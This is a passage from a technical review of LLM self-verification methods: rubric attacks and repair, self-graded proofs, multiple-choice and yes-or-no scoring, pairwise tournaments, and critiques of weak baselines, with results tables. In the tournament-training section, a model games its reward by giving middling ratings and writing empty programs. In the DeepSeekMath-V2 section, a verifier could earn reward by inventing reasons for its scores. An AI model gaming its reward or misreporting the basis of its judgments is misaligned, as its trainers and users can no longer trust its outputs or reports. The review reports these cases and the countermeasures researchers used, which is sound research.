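To find out which checks mattered, they divided responsibility for each rejected report equally among the checks it failed. If a report failed three checks, each received a third of the credit if the report was flawed, or a third of the blame if it was correct. Models often deleted useful checks during review. Of the 186 checks they deleted, 78 had caught a flawed report that no other check caught, and only two had received any blame for rejecting a correct one.

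RubricArmor, the method of Yang and colleagues, gives the model more to go on than its own opinion of the rubric. It tries to write a bad answer that the rubric would accept:

1. The model writes a rubric for the task.
2. Acting as an attacker, it writes a seriously flawed answer that should pass every criterion, and describes the flaw.
3. A separate judge checks the answer against the rubric. If the answer passes, the model confirms in a new prompt, without seeing the rubric, that the flaw is real and serious.
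4. If the attack succeeds, the model changes the rubric to catch the flaw. The flawed answer must then fail at least one criterion, and the model reviews the other criteria to make sure that they are still valid.
5. The process continues for up to seven rounds, or until three rounds in a row produce no change.

In the Paris example, the attack shows that the rubric doesn't check the continent, and the repair adds that check. This replaces a vague question ("Is anything missing?") with a specific one about an answer the model can read.

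Yang and colleagues tested the method on nine sets of answer pairs. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote the rubrics, and GPT-4.1 mini judged the answers, which other models or people had written.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One rubric, written from the question | 70.1% |
| TICK | 71.0% |
| Best rival method | 74.0% |
| RubricArmor | 77.1% |
| RubricArmor, describing flaws without writing an answer | 71.7% |
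| RubricArmor, writing answers that need not be flawed | 72.8% |

TICK's checklist was less than a point better than an ordinary rubric. RubricArmor gained seven points, but most of that gain disappeared when the attacker only described possible flaws. That version scored 69.1% on difficult chat questions, compared with 74.7% for the original rubric. This is consistent with the harm from self-review in the security reports, where the model also changed criteria without testing them on an actual answer.

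The improvement also didn't come from making the rubrics much longer. On JudgeBench, the average number of criteria rose only from 4.36 to 4.66.

How much the method helps depends on the model that writes the rubric. On JudgeBench, it raised the score with Flash-Lite's rubrics from 62.1% to 73.6%. With rubrics from GLM-5.1, a stronger model, the score rose only from 85.4% to 86.3%. GPT-4.1 mini was the judge in both cases, so GLM-5.1's initial rubrics must have been much more informative.

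A likely reason is that Yang and colleagues ask for criteria that include the facts needed to judge an answer. For a question with an objectively correct answer, the rubric writer then has to work out much of the solution and put it in the rubric. This makes the answer easier to judge, but a self-written rubric then depends heavily on whether the model can solve the problem. When a model checks its own wrong answer, the rubric may contain the same mistake, and an attacker prone to that mistake may not flag it.

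The paper's "Direct" baseline is a rubric written in one attempt. The results therefore show that attacking and repairing a rubric improves it. They don't show that RubricArmor is better than simply prompting a model for a verdict without a rubric. RubricArmor also takes several calls per round, which a system could otherwise use for additional verdicts without a rubric.

### Grading its own proofs

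In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to prove theorems and grade its own proofs using a rubric that people wrote. A complete and rigorous proof scores 1, a generally sound proof with minor errors or omissions scores 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error scores 0.

Shao and colleagues asked a model that had not been trained as a grader to write a proof and evaluate it in the same response. Even with the rubric, the model tended to call the proof correct when a separately trained verifier could easily find flaws.

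The verifier was trained on proofs that mathematicians had scored. If the mathematicians scored a proof s and the verifier scored it s′, the verifier's reward was 1 − |s′ − s|. The verifier could therefore earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score and inventing the reason. To prevent this, another grader, trained on the mathematicians' ratings of the verifier's reports, checked whether the reported problems were real and justified the score.

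Adding the second grader's rating to the reward raised the average quality of the reports from 0.85 to 0.96, as measured by the second grader itself. The explanations were therefore more trustworthy, which matters when a model uses them to revise a proof, but the scores were no more accurate than before.

The model that writes the proofs learned to grade itself from a combined reward. For a response in the right format, this was

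reward = 0.76s + 0.24(1 − |s′ − s|)q,

where s is now the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the model's own score, and q is the quality of its self-evaluation. With a perfect evaluation, a correct proof that the model recognizes as correct earns 1. A wrong proof earns 0.24 if the model admits that it is wrong and nothing if the model claims that it is right. The model therefore gains by being honest about a failure, but gains more by finding and fixing the error.

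For the hardest problems, the trained model wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then used its own criticism to revise the best proofs until one passed all 64 checks, for at most 16 rounds. Mathematicians judged the final results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90.

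These scores are strong evidence that a model can learn to check its own proofs well enough to guide a long search. They don't show how much the rubric contributed, because the experiment didn't include a model trained to judge proofs only as right or wrong. The rubric is also short and the same for every problem, so most of the skill probably came from the training on expert scores.

The closest test of rubrics that the model writes itself is a smaller experiment by Kawabata and Sugawara. Qwen3-8B wrote up to 16 answers to each question, and the C2 system built from the same model chose the best. Using C2 instead of a trained judge without rubrics raised accuracy from 90.2% to 92.6% on MATH-500 and from 44.4% to 47.5% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, the gain was only 0.4 points. The gains may come partly from extra computation,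 because the experiment did not give the judge without rubrics extra votes to match C2's computation or compare either system with a majority vote.

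## Does turning the check into a multiple-choice question help?

In several of the rubric experiments, the judge only had to choose the better of two answers. That is a multiple-choice question, and a model can answer one without a rubric. It picks from a short list, and a program turns the pick, or the probability of each option, into a score. The list takes one of three forms:

- True or false: the model sees one proposed answer and replies "True" or "False". The score is the probability of "True", which Kadavath and colleagues call P(True).
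- Lettered samples: the model sees several of its own answers marked A, B, C and so on, often with "none of the above" at the end. Each answer's score is the probability of its letter, as in the method of Ren and colleagues.
- Pairs: the model sees two answers and picks the better one. A tournament repeats this with different pairs, and an answer's score is its number of wins or how long it survives.

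P(True) is prompted verification with a probability in place of a verdict, much like the true/false variant of Weng and colleagues. In the other two forms, the model picks the best candidate answer without judging whether any of them is right, so it can do the task perfectly and still return a wrong answer if all the candidates are wrong.

### Why score a letter instead of a sentence?

The probability a model assigns to its answer, which is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, is a poor predictor of whether the answer is right.

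One reason is that the same answer can be worded in many ways. Suppose a model is 90% sure that Mia has 51 pencils left, and would express this in 30 equally likely ways. Each sentence then has a probability of 3%. Longer sentences also tend to have lower probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.8, a 5-token sentence has a probability of 33% and a 15-token sentence has a probability of 3.5%, whether or not either is true.

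A letter avoids both problems because it is a single token that can't be worded another way. Kadavath and colleagues tested models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters on a wide range of multiple-choice questions. The largest were well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers they gave an 80% probability were right. This calibration depended on the model seeing all the options before choosing and answering with a letter, and it improved further with worked examples in the prompt.

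A model can be well calibrated and still be unable to tell right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that solves 60% of problems and gives every answer a 60% probability of being correct is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for choosing between answers. When the models judged their own samples, which was harder than ordinary true/false questions, adding examples to the prompt improved calibration much more than it improved their ability to separate right answers from wrong ones.

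Most of these models had only learned to predict text. Versions also trained on human feedback looked badly calibrated at first, but adjusting the temperature largely fixed this.

### What can go wrong with the list?

Take the candidate answers for Mia's problem, 60 and 51, and add "none of the above". Suppose that a model gives these probabilities when a program lists the candidates in each order:

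| Order of the options | 60 | 51 | None of the above |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A) 60, (B) 51, (C) none of the above | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| (A) 51, (B) 60, (C) none of the above | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The model picks whichever candidate comes first, so asking once would give 60 or 51 depending on the order. Averaging over both orders cancels this preference and gives 51.

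*Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) traces this bias mainly to the option letters. A model gives some letters more probability than others, regardless of the options' content. A preference for certain positions in the list also contributes, but less regularly, and it varies between models and tasks.

The simplest remedy is to shuffle the options and average the results, but four options have 24 possible orders and five have 120. Rotating the list so that each option appears once under each letter takes only as many calls as there are options. The same paper proposes a correction called PriDe, which estimates a model's general bias toward each letter and removes it from the model's probabilities. PriDe needs no answer key and hardly any extra computation.

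Another approach is to read the answer the model writes out and ignore the probabilities it assigns to the option letters. *Look at the Text* (2024) compares the two methods and argues that models trained to follow instructions are more robust to changes in the options than their letter probabilities suggest.

Near-duplicates can also make a wrong answer win by splitting the right answer's probability. If the list contains 60, "51" and "51 pencils", the 0.50 that belonged to 51 may split into 0.25 and 0.25, and 60 then wins with 0.40. A program can merge answers that contain the same number, but it can't easily tell when two sentences mean the same thing. Two different sentences can also both be true.

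Splitting probability among several right answers also makes scores hard to compare across questions. A model that puts 90% of its probability on right answers might give 0.9 to the only right answer on one list and 0.45 to each of two right answers on another. A system that abstains when the top score is low would then withhold an answer on the second list, even though the model put only 10% of its probability on wrong answers.

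Finally, the list may contain no right answer. If the candidates are 60 and 41 and both are wrong, the model still has to choose one, and its choice can get a high probability just because the other is worse. Adding a "none of the above" option lets the model reject both.

A "none of the above" option needs careful handling, because Kadavath and colleagues found that replacing one of the answer options with it made their models less accurate and less well calibrated. Ren and colleagues use it only as a warning and never select it, so their method still returns the candidate with the highest probability.

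### Is it better to choose a letter or answer yes or no?

Ren and colleagues compared these scores using PaLM 2. The model wrote four answers to each of the 817 TruthfulQA questions, and a program removed exact repeats. For the question of what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, the candidate answers include that the seeds pass through you and that they grow in your stomach. The model also summarized 1,000 Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset.

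In the table, "ranking" is the chance that, among the selected answers, a right one scores higher than a wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. Phalod used the same measure. For TL;DR, a summary counts as right if another model, trained on human ratings, judged it to be good.

| Score | TruthfulQA: selected answer right | TruthfulQA: ranking | TL;DR: selected summary good | TL;DR: ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
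| Probability of the whole answer, adjusted for length | 52.8% | 50.1% | 69.4% | 53.2% |
| Letter | 58.3% | 53.2% | 70.2% | 46.7% |
| Letter, with "none of the above" as a warning | 58.1% | 72.6% | 70.8% | 49.5% |
| Yes or no for each answer | 59.1% | 73.8% | 68.7% | 52.3% |
| Hybrid | 58.1% | 75.3% | 70.8% | 52.1% |

In the hybrid method, the model chooses an answer by letter and is then asked whether that answer is correct. The score is the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "none of the above".

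On TruthfulQA, choosing a letter and asking a yes-or-no question selected about equally good answers, with a difference of seven questions. But the winning letter's probability was almost useless for deciding when to trust the answer. The probability of "none of the above" was much better, and nearly as good as the yes-or-no question. This makes sense because the winning letter's probability depends on the other options, while "none of the above" is close to asking whether any option is right.

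With letters, the older GPT-3 selected a correct answer to 72.2% of the TruthfulQA questions, compared with 67.8% with yes or no, a difference of about 36 questions. However, both scores were slightly worse than chance at ranking the selected answers by correctness. They ranked the summaries similarly poorly, but the model that judged the summaries agreed with people only 71% of the time, so even a good score might have looked bad.

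The lettered list's main advantage is that it covers all four answers in one call, while the direct question needs one call per answer. The hybrid therefore takes two calls. Averaging over every order of the four answers to reduce position bias would take 24 calls. It raised PaLM 2's accuracy by only 0.6 points on TruthfulQA and 0.5 on TL;DR, so Ren and colleagues left it out. Position bias mattered little in this test, though it may be a serious problem in general.

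Another method combines the formats by showing the model its other samples while asking about one of them. Kadavath and colleagues found that this could improve P(True) significantly. Ren and colleagues got mixed results. PaLM 2's ranking fell from 73.8% to 68.8% on TruthfulQA but rose from 52.3% to 55.2% on TL;DR.

### How do the formats compare across models?

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, compared formats on GSM8K using 21 models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. All were base models, which have not yet trained to follow instructions. Each wrote 128 solutions to every question and then checked them in several ways:

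- What the paper calls "multiple choice" is really P(True). The model labels one solution "Correct" or "Incorrect", and the score is the probability of "Correct".
- In the reasoned version, the model explains its judgment and then rates the solution from 1 to 10.
- In the tournament, the model compares solutions in pairs and only the winners go on to the next round.

The table shows, for six of the models, how many percentage points more accurate the solutions that passed the check were than the full set. This measure is similar to the verifier gain of Lu and colleagues.

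| Model | Accuracy without a check | Top 20% by probability of "Correct" | Probability of "Correct" at least 0.8 | Reasoned rating of at least 8 | Tournament, five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 7B | 53.2% | +7.4 | +6.1 | +1.8 | +3.6 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 63.9% | −5.6 | −1.1 | +1.7 | +3.2 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 70.3% | −2.0 | +1.1 | +1.8 | −1.0 |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 74.6% | +4.8 | +4.0 | +2.5 | +6.4 |
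| Llama 3.1 70B | 71.7% | +6.8 | +0.9 | +2.7 | −0.4 |
| Yi-1.5 9B | 61.0% | +7.5 | +5.7 | +3.6 | +7.8 |

Keeping the top 20% of solutions by the probability of "Correct" gained an average of 3.6 points across all 21 models, compared with 2.6 for the tournament and 1.9 for the reasoned rating. But it made some medium-sized models worse, so Song and colleagues rightly conclude that reasoned checks are more stable.

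These averages compare filters that differ in strictness. Every model whose ratings were examined gave 10 out of 10 more often than any other rating, so a cutoff of 8 probably removes few solutions. The top-20% rule always removes four in five. The tournament is the strictest, since five rounds leave only one solution in 32, but it gained less than the top-20% rule. A single wrong comparison in a tournament can eliminate a correct solution.

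The cutoff matters as much as the format. Requiring a probability of at least 0.8 gained an average of 1.1 points, less than a third of the gain from taking the top 20% of solutions for each question. So for these models, the probability of "Correct" was more useful for ranking solutions to the same question than for measuring confidence across questions. This weakens the argument from calibration, which depends on the value of the probability itself.

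The paper also describes the smallest models as unable to improve on their own answers with nearly any method, but in its detailed results the top-20% rule gained 3.4 points for Qwen2 with 0.5 billion parameters and 2.2 for Llama 2 with 7 billion.

Different formats seem to catch partly different mistakes. For Qwen1.5 7B, the correlation between the probability of "Correct" and a reasoned right-or-wrong verdict was only 0.24. Keeping only solutions that passed both checks gained 9.0 points, compared with 7.5 and 4.0 for the two checks alone. Part of that gain must come from stricter filtering. The correlation was also higher in the largest Qwen1.5 model, at 0.43.

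No format is likely to help if the model lacks the knowledge it needs. On Natural Questions, which tests factual recall, filtering by the probability of "Correct" didn't improve any model's score by as much as one point. On small Sudoku puzzles, using checks that included reasoning, most models gained nothing, even though a finished grid is easy to check. A few of the largest models did improve, such as Qwen2 72B, whose accuracy rose from 8.8% to 25.8%.

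### Does a model choose better than chance from its own answers?

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, tested the lettered-list format in its simplest form, using numbers for the options. (This is not the team behind FOBAR.) A model answered each question several times, saw its answers as a numbered list, and picked the best. They compared the accuracy of its picks with that of random picks from the same list, which is the accuracy of a single answer. These are the results for some of the 14 models, with the random pick first and the model's choice second:

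| Model | GSM8K | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 42.5% → 36.6% | 47.8% → 46.2% | 48.6% → 49.5% |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 59.6% → 60.9% | 58.8% → 55.4% | 61.1% → 60.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 75.3% → 76.4% | 67.1% → 69.2% | 65.7% → 66.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.6% → 94.3% | 79.9% → 80.1% | 77.4% → 79.1% |

They also used MT-Bench, which tests how well models follow instructions. Across the four tasks, the model's choice was significantly better than a random pick in only two cases, both on TriviaQA. They conclude that models are not reliably better at choosing among their own answers than at producing them.

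The experiment can't rule out small gains, because one point on the 1,319 GSM8K questions is only about 13 questions. When a model's reply didn't name an option, the model received the score of its worst answer, which lowers its result. This usually affected fewer than 5% of replies, but many of the differences are smaller than that. For a strong model such as GPT-4 Turbo, the options may also have differed little, since several samples will often contain the same right answer.

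The result is still discouraging, because a random pick is a very weak baseline. In FOBAR's tests, a majority vote alone raised GPT-3.5's score by two to three points over a single solution. A selection method that beats a random pick by one point would probably do worse than a majority vote.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues also changed parts of the procedure to see whether the format was the problem. Reordering the candidates hardly changed the results. Rating each answer separately and taking the best worked about as well as choosing from a list. More worked examples in the prompt helped a little, but not consistently.

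Making the wrong answers easier to reject did help. For TriviaQA, a model's wrong answers were replaced with right answers to other questions. For GSM8K, the wrong answers were multiplied or divided by 100. All the models tested then did better, and on TriviaQA they beat a random pick by a wide margin. So the models understood the task but couldn't reject plausible mistakes of their own. Changing the format of the question doesn't remove those correlated errors.

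Flan-T5 and Flan-UL2, which learned by filling gaps in text instead of only predicting the next token, did unusually well. Flan-T5's accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 28.7% when the answer was picked at random to 34.5% when the model chose it, and on TruthfulQA it rose from 20.1% to 26.1%. This could mean that next-token training is part of the problem, but these two models also differ from the others in their training data, and both are weak by current standards.

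### Does a list of options help a model correct itself?

A model can also use multiple choice to revise an answer. Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, gave six models the same questions in two forms. The models wrote a free answer in one form and picked from the dataset's list of options in the other. They then reviewed their previous answers up to five times.

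When the models answered freely, accuracy rose quickly in the first round or two, then levelled off or fell as they began to replace right answers with wrong ones. When they chose from a list, they changed their answers much less often, so they kept nearly all their right answers but also most of their wrong ones. Rahmani and colleagues call this "logit inertia", meaning that an option with a low probability at the start rarely becomes the most likely one. This explanation is plausible, but they measured how often answers changed, not the probabilities themselves.

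Which format was more accurate depended on the task. On questions about what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, the best models reached about 50% with a list of answers to choose from and less than 20% without one. On a small set of TruthfulQA questions, the models were more accurate without a list. Neither gap is strong evidence that one format is better, because guessing among four options scores 25%, the two formats were graded differently, and a list of common misconceptions can suggest a false answer to the model.

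The list had another big advantage for self-verification because it came from the dataset and always included the right answer. A list of the model's own samples may not include it, and a model that sticks to its first choice can't add a missing answer. In both formats, most of the benefit came in the first two rounds, so there is little reason to run more.

### What does comparing two solutions add?

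Two solutions that disagree must diverge at some point, and at least one of them is wrong from that point on. The model can look for the mistake there, which may matter a lot because finding the mistake was the bottleneck in the tests by Tyen and colleagues.

Zhao and colleagues used this idea to break ties in their search with Gemini 1.5 Pro. In each comparison between two of the leading solutions, the model found where they diverged and decided which was right at each point. It repeated every comparison 100 times, and the solution that won the most matchups became the answer.

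The tie-break added ten right answers on MATH (from 457 to 467 out of 500) and ten on LiveBench Math, but only three on LiveBench Reasoning and one on AIME. These are good gains for the computation involved. Comparing three solutions takes 300 calls, 100 for each pair, while scoring 200 solutions directly can take 10,000. Another 300 direct verdicts might also have separated some of the leading solutions, but the experiment didn't test this.

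The hard-case benchmark of Zhao and colleagues is a less favourable test. The model is given a right and a wrong solution together and must pick the right one. GPT-4o did so only 43.2% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing.

The same models also judged these solutions one at a time, so we can work out how often direct verdicts would have picked the right one. Suppose a program picks the solution that the model accepts, and tosses a coin if it accepts or rejects both. If a is the share of right solutions accepted and f the share of wrong ones accepted, the program picks correctly with probability

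(1 + a − f)/2,

which is exactly the balanced accuracy. The table compares this with the model's own choices.

| Model | Two direct verdicts | One comparison | Majority of five comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.8% | 43.2% | 35.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56.1% | 56.1% | 61.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 59.0% | 58.0% | 58.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 66.0% | 80.0% | 89.1% |
| o1-preview | 84.4% | 84.5% | 92.0% |

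For three of the five models, one comparison was about as accurate as two direct verdicts. GPT-4o did much worse when it compared the solutions, and the Thinking version of Gemini 2.0 Flash did much better, so comparing isn't always easier than judging. Comparing seems to help most when a model can reason at length about where the solutions differ, but o1-preview can also do that and gained nothing from a single comparison.

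Repetition amplified each model's existing tendency, as it did with direct verdicts, making the strongest models better and GPT-4o worse. GPT-4o's score also reflects the choice of hard cases, where the wrong solutions are likely to be unusually convincing. None of these models wrote the solutions, so the test doesn't measure self-verification.

### Can a tournament replace individual ratings?

Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, made pairwise comparison the main check instead of a tie-break. The same model writes the solutions and compares them. With 16 solutions there are 120 possible pairs, so the method chooses which ones to compare:

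1. The model compares two solutions and rates each from 1 to 10.
2. Every solution first takes part in at least two comparisons, so that one unlucky opponent doesn't decide its fate.
3. The program ranks the solutions and pairs those with similar scores, as in a Swiss-system chess tournament. Close calls are where another comparison is most informative.
4. This continues until the budget runs out, at one, two or three comparisons for each solution in the pool. The solution with the highest score wins.

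A clear win counts more than a narrow one. If two solutions are rated r₁ and r₂, their comparison has weight |r₁ − r₂|/9, with a minimum of 0.1. A solution's score is its weighted share of wins. If a solution beats one opponent 9 to 3 and loses to another 5 to 6, the weights are 6/9 and 1/9, so its score is 6/7, or about 0.86, compared with an unweighted win rate of 0.5.

In the baseline, the model rates each solution once, from 1 to 10, without seeing the others. The table shows accuracy when a model chose from its own solutions. It had 16 for each problem in CodeContests, a set of competitive programming tasks, and eight for each issue in SWE-bench Lite, which asks for fixes to real software.

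| Model and benchmark | Individual ratings | Tournament |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, CodeContests (165 problems) | 66.1% | 73.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, CodeContests (165 problems) | 39.4% | 46.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, SWE-bench Lite (300 issues) | 28.3% | 33.3% |

On SWE-bench Lite, the first fix that Gemini wrote was right 26.3% of the time. Compared with this unchecked baseline, individual ratings led to about six more solved issues, and comparisons led to about 21 more. The model saw only each issue's description and the proposed changes, and could not run the code, so this is a test of self-verification.

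On HMMT, a mathematics competition, the tournament also raised GPT-OSS-20B's score by 10.0 points and Qwen3-4B-Instruct's by 6.7, but those gains are only three and two more correct answers out of 30. The paper doesn't compare the tournament with a majority vote on HMMT. A majority vote is rarely possible for programs, because two correct programs can look completely different, so a good tournament is more valuable for code than for mathematics.

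Individual ratings fail mainly because too many solutions get the same score. In one coding problem, Qwen gave 12 of its 16 solutions the full 10 out of 10, and the program picked one that was too slow for large inputs. In the tournament, a faster solution won. In another problem, the model rated the only correct solution 8 and a wrong one 10 when it scored them individually, but the correct solution won its comparisons.

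Singh and colleagues also gave both methods 64 calls per problem. The tournament used 16 to write solutions and 48 to compare them, and individual rating used 32 to write and 32 to rate. Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged about 45% on the coding benchmarks with the tournament and 33% with individual rating. The methods are matched only on the number of calls, since a prompt with two solutions is longer than a prompt with one.

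The bigger weakness of this comparison is that the baseline rates each solution only once, while the 48 pairwise calls rate each of the 16 solutions six times on average. Zhao and colleagues averaged up to 50 verdicts, which can separate solutions that look identical after one. Rating each solution individually three times would also use 48 calls, and would show whether the gain comes from seeing two solutions together or from checking each one more often.

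Part of the gain comes from choosing the pairs well. With GPT-OSS-20B and 48 comparisons, the tournament solved 76.3% of 131 recent coding problems, five more problems than when the program paired solutions at random (72.5%).

Training can make a model better at comparing. Singh and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct simultaneously to write programs and to judge pairs of them, using software tests to decide which were correct. The model exploited the reward in two ways. It could give every program a middling rating, which is never very wrong, so the researchers rewarded only ratings close to the truth. It could also write empty programs, which are easy to recognize as wrong, so they trained the judge only on pairs with at least one correct program.

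On LiveCodeBench, another set of programming problems, the resulting model solved 53.9% of problems by comparing 16 of its own programs in pairs and choosing one. A version trained the same way to rate programs individually solved 47.4%. However, the pairwise model made 32 checks per problem and the other made 16, so some of the difference may come from the extra checks.

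## Does any scheme beat plain prompting at the same cost?

If a scheme uses 100 model calls, a fair test allows the alternatives 100 calls too. Few of the experiments described so far did this. The table compares each of the main schemes with the strongest alternative it was tested against. Differences are in percentage points, and a positive number means the scheme did better. For SelfCheck and for describing code, the differences are in the accuracy of the verdicts. For the other schemes, they are in the accuracy of the answers given or chosen.

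| Scheme | Models | Tasks | Strongest rival | Direct check tested? | Cost matched? | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the problem, with voting (RCoT) | ChatGPT | Seven sets of arithmetic problems | Vote of 30 solutions | No, only a reminder to double-check | Roughly, in tokens | +1.0 |
| Describing code first (Patel and colleagues) | GPT-4o-mini | HumanEval in C++; APPS | Direct verdict | Yes | No | +13.3; +0.3 |
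| Masking after a vote (Weng and colleagues) | code-davinci-002 | GSM8K | Majority vote | Only as a true/false variant | No | +0.3 |
| Masking combined with votes (FOBAR) | GPT-3.5; GPT-4 | Six sets of math problems | Majority vote | No | No | About +1; +0.3 |
| Masking one key condition (ProCo) | GPT-3.5 | Four factual benchmarks | Chain of verification | Only as a prompt to review and revise | No | +3.2 |
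| Redoing each step (SelfCheck) | GPT-3.5 | 100 MathQA questions | Direct check of each step, with filtered facts and a worked example | Yes | No | +2.5 |
| Self-written rubric | GPT-OSS-120B; Gemini 3 Flash; GPT-5.4 | RubricBench | Direct choice | Yes | No | +3.8; +2.2; −0.8 |
| Trained rubric writer and judge (C2) | Tulu 3 and Qwen3, 8B | RewardBench | Repeated votes by a trained judge without rubrics | Yes | Yes, in tokens | +2 to +3 |
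| Lettered list (Ren and colleagues) | PaLM 2; GPT-3 | TruthfulQA | A yes-or-no question about each answer | Yes | No, the list was cheaper | −0.8; +4.4 |
| Pairwise tournament (Singh and colleagues) | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Programming | Individual ratings | Yes | Yes, in calls | About +12 |

Only C2 and the tournament were compared with direct checking at roughly equal compute. But C2 requires extra training, and its RewardBench test doesn't use the model's own answers. The tournament's baseline rated each solution only once. So no row in the table compares a scheme that needs no extra training with repeated direct verdicts on the same set of the model's own answers.

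### What does masking cost?

FOBAR shows how large the imbalance can be. Suppose that a GSM8K problem contains four numbers, which is about average, and that GPT-3.5's ten solutions end in three different answers. FOBAR hides each number once for each answer, which makes 4 × 3 = 12 backward questions, and the model attempts each of them eight times. That adds 96 calls to the first ten. The majority vote used only the first ten, so FOBAR's gain on this problem would cost more than ten times as many calls. (The average cost is lower, because there is nothing to decide when all ten solutions agree.)

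Jiang and colleagues reply that voting had stopped improving as they added samples, so more votes would not have closed the gap. The results for Gemini 1.5 Pro support this, since 1,000 votes were hardly better than 200. However, voting may still be improving at ten samples. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, measured majority voting on GSM8K with a version of GPT-3.5. Accuracy was 82.5% with three solutions, 85.3% with six and 88.2% with nine, so it was still rising at nine. Their prompts differed from those of Jiang and colleagues, so this doesn't refute the reply, but it suggests that ten votes is a weak baseline.

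The reply also leaves out direct verdicts. The same 96 calls could instead produce 32 verdicts on each of the three answers. A score averaged over 32 verdicts has a standard error of at most 0.09, which is small enough to separate answers that the model judges clearly differently.

A fair comparison of masking with averaged direct verdicts should start both methods from the same solutions. FOBAR multiplies matches by votes, so the verdict method should also combine its scores with the votes. Its prompt should be well written and let the model reason. A separate set of runs should use the whole budget to generate more solutions. Tokens are a better measure of the budget than calls, because the model has to read a solution to give a direct verdict but not to answer a backward question.

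The test also needs enough problems. Suppose exactly one of the two methods is right on 40 of the 1,319 GSM8K problems. For the difference to be statistically significant, one method would have to be right on at least 27 of those 40, a lead of 14 problems, or 1.1 points. With GPT-4, FOBAR's lead over voting was about eight problems. Testing current models would also require harder problems, because they make so few mistakes on GSM8K.

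### Weak baselines and hidden answer keys

Huang and colleagues found two other ways early papers made self-correction look better than it was. Some studies used the answer key to decide when to stop, so the model revised only wrong answers. Huang and colleagues repeated those experiments, allowing up to two rounds of revision, first with the key and then without it.

| Model and benchmark | First answer | Revised, stopping with the answer key | Revised twice, without the key |
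|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

Most of the gain comes from the answer key because it keeps the model from changing any right answer. On CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question, random guessing with the key would produce nearly the whole gain. GPT-3.5 first got 24.2% of the questions wrong. Guessing among the remaining options would correct a quarter of these on the first retry and a third of the rest on the second, or half in all. Accuracy would then be 87.9%, only 1.8 points below the reported result.

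Huang and colleagues tried three feedback prompts with GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2, and all three made accuracy lower than that of the first answer on both benchmarks. The size of the drop depended heavily on the wording. After one round on GSM8K, Llama 2 fell from 62.0% to 43.5% with one prompt and to 58.0% with another.

A poor first prompt, probably unintentional, also made self-correction look more effective than it was. On one benchmark, a model must write text that includes a set of required concepts. In the original study, self-correction raised the score from 44.0 to 67.0 using seven calls. Huang and colleagues stated the requirements clearly in the first prompt and scored 81.8 with one call. Self-correction then lowered the score to 75.1.

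They also compared multi-agent debate, in which copies of a model criticize one another's answers, with voting over the same number of responses. Three copies reached 83.2% on GSM8K after one round of debate, which took six responses. A vote of three solutions scored 82.5%, but a vote of six scored 85.3%. With nine responses each, voting scored 88.2% and debate 83.0%.

These experiments show how much a result can depend on the baseline, a problem that also affected ProCo's headline gains. They used 2023 models and mostly tested revision, so they don't show that a model's verdicts are useless for choosing among several answers.

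Kamoi and colleagues turned these criticisms into a set of requirements. They reviewed studies up to May 2024 and found none in which a prompted model's own feedback reliably improved its best first answers, except on tasks that are unusually easy to check, such as listing items that the model can check one at a time.

They separate two questions that papers often mix up. To show that a model can improve its own answer, an experiment has to start from the best answer the model can give. To show that a method is better than the alternatives, it can start from weaker answers but has to beat strong rivals. For the second question, which is the one that matters here, Kamoi and colleagues require that:

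- the method never uses correct answers, even as a signal to stop
- its rivals include strong methods, such as majority voting and ranking several answers, at comparable computational cost
- the paper reports the cost and data of any training

They also recommend measuring how often the feedback itself is right, because final accuracy can be high even when the check is poor. A study that claims self-correction fails must, in their view, use strong prompts for it. Papers that claim direct checking fails should likewise test it with strong prompts.

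### Direct questions against questions the model writes

Several 2026 studies compare structured checks with plain ones. *When to Rethink* (Zhu, Zhu et al., 2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that answers questions about images. The model gave an answer, checked it, and tried again if its verdict was "no". In one group of runs, it judged the answer directly with one of five prompts. In the other, it first wrote and answered one to three checking questions, much as in chain of verification.

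| Check | VQA (photographs) | ScienceQA | TableVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.41% | 79.83% | 52.76% |
| Direct, worst of five prompts | 47.23% | 81.64% | 55.00% |
| Direct, best of five prompts | 52.36% | 82.20% | 57.00% |
| One self-written question | 51.72% | 81.36% | 53.66% |
| Two self-written questions | 50.64% | 80.94% | 52.11% |
| Three self-written questions | 50.21% | 80.58% | 51.44% |

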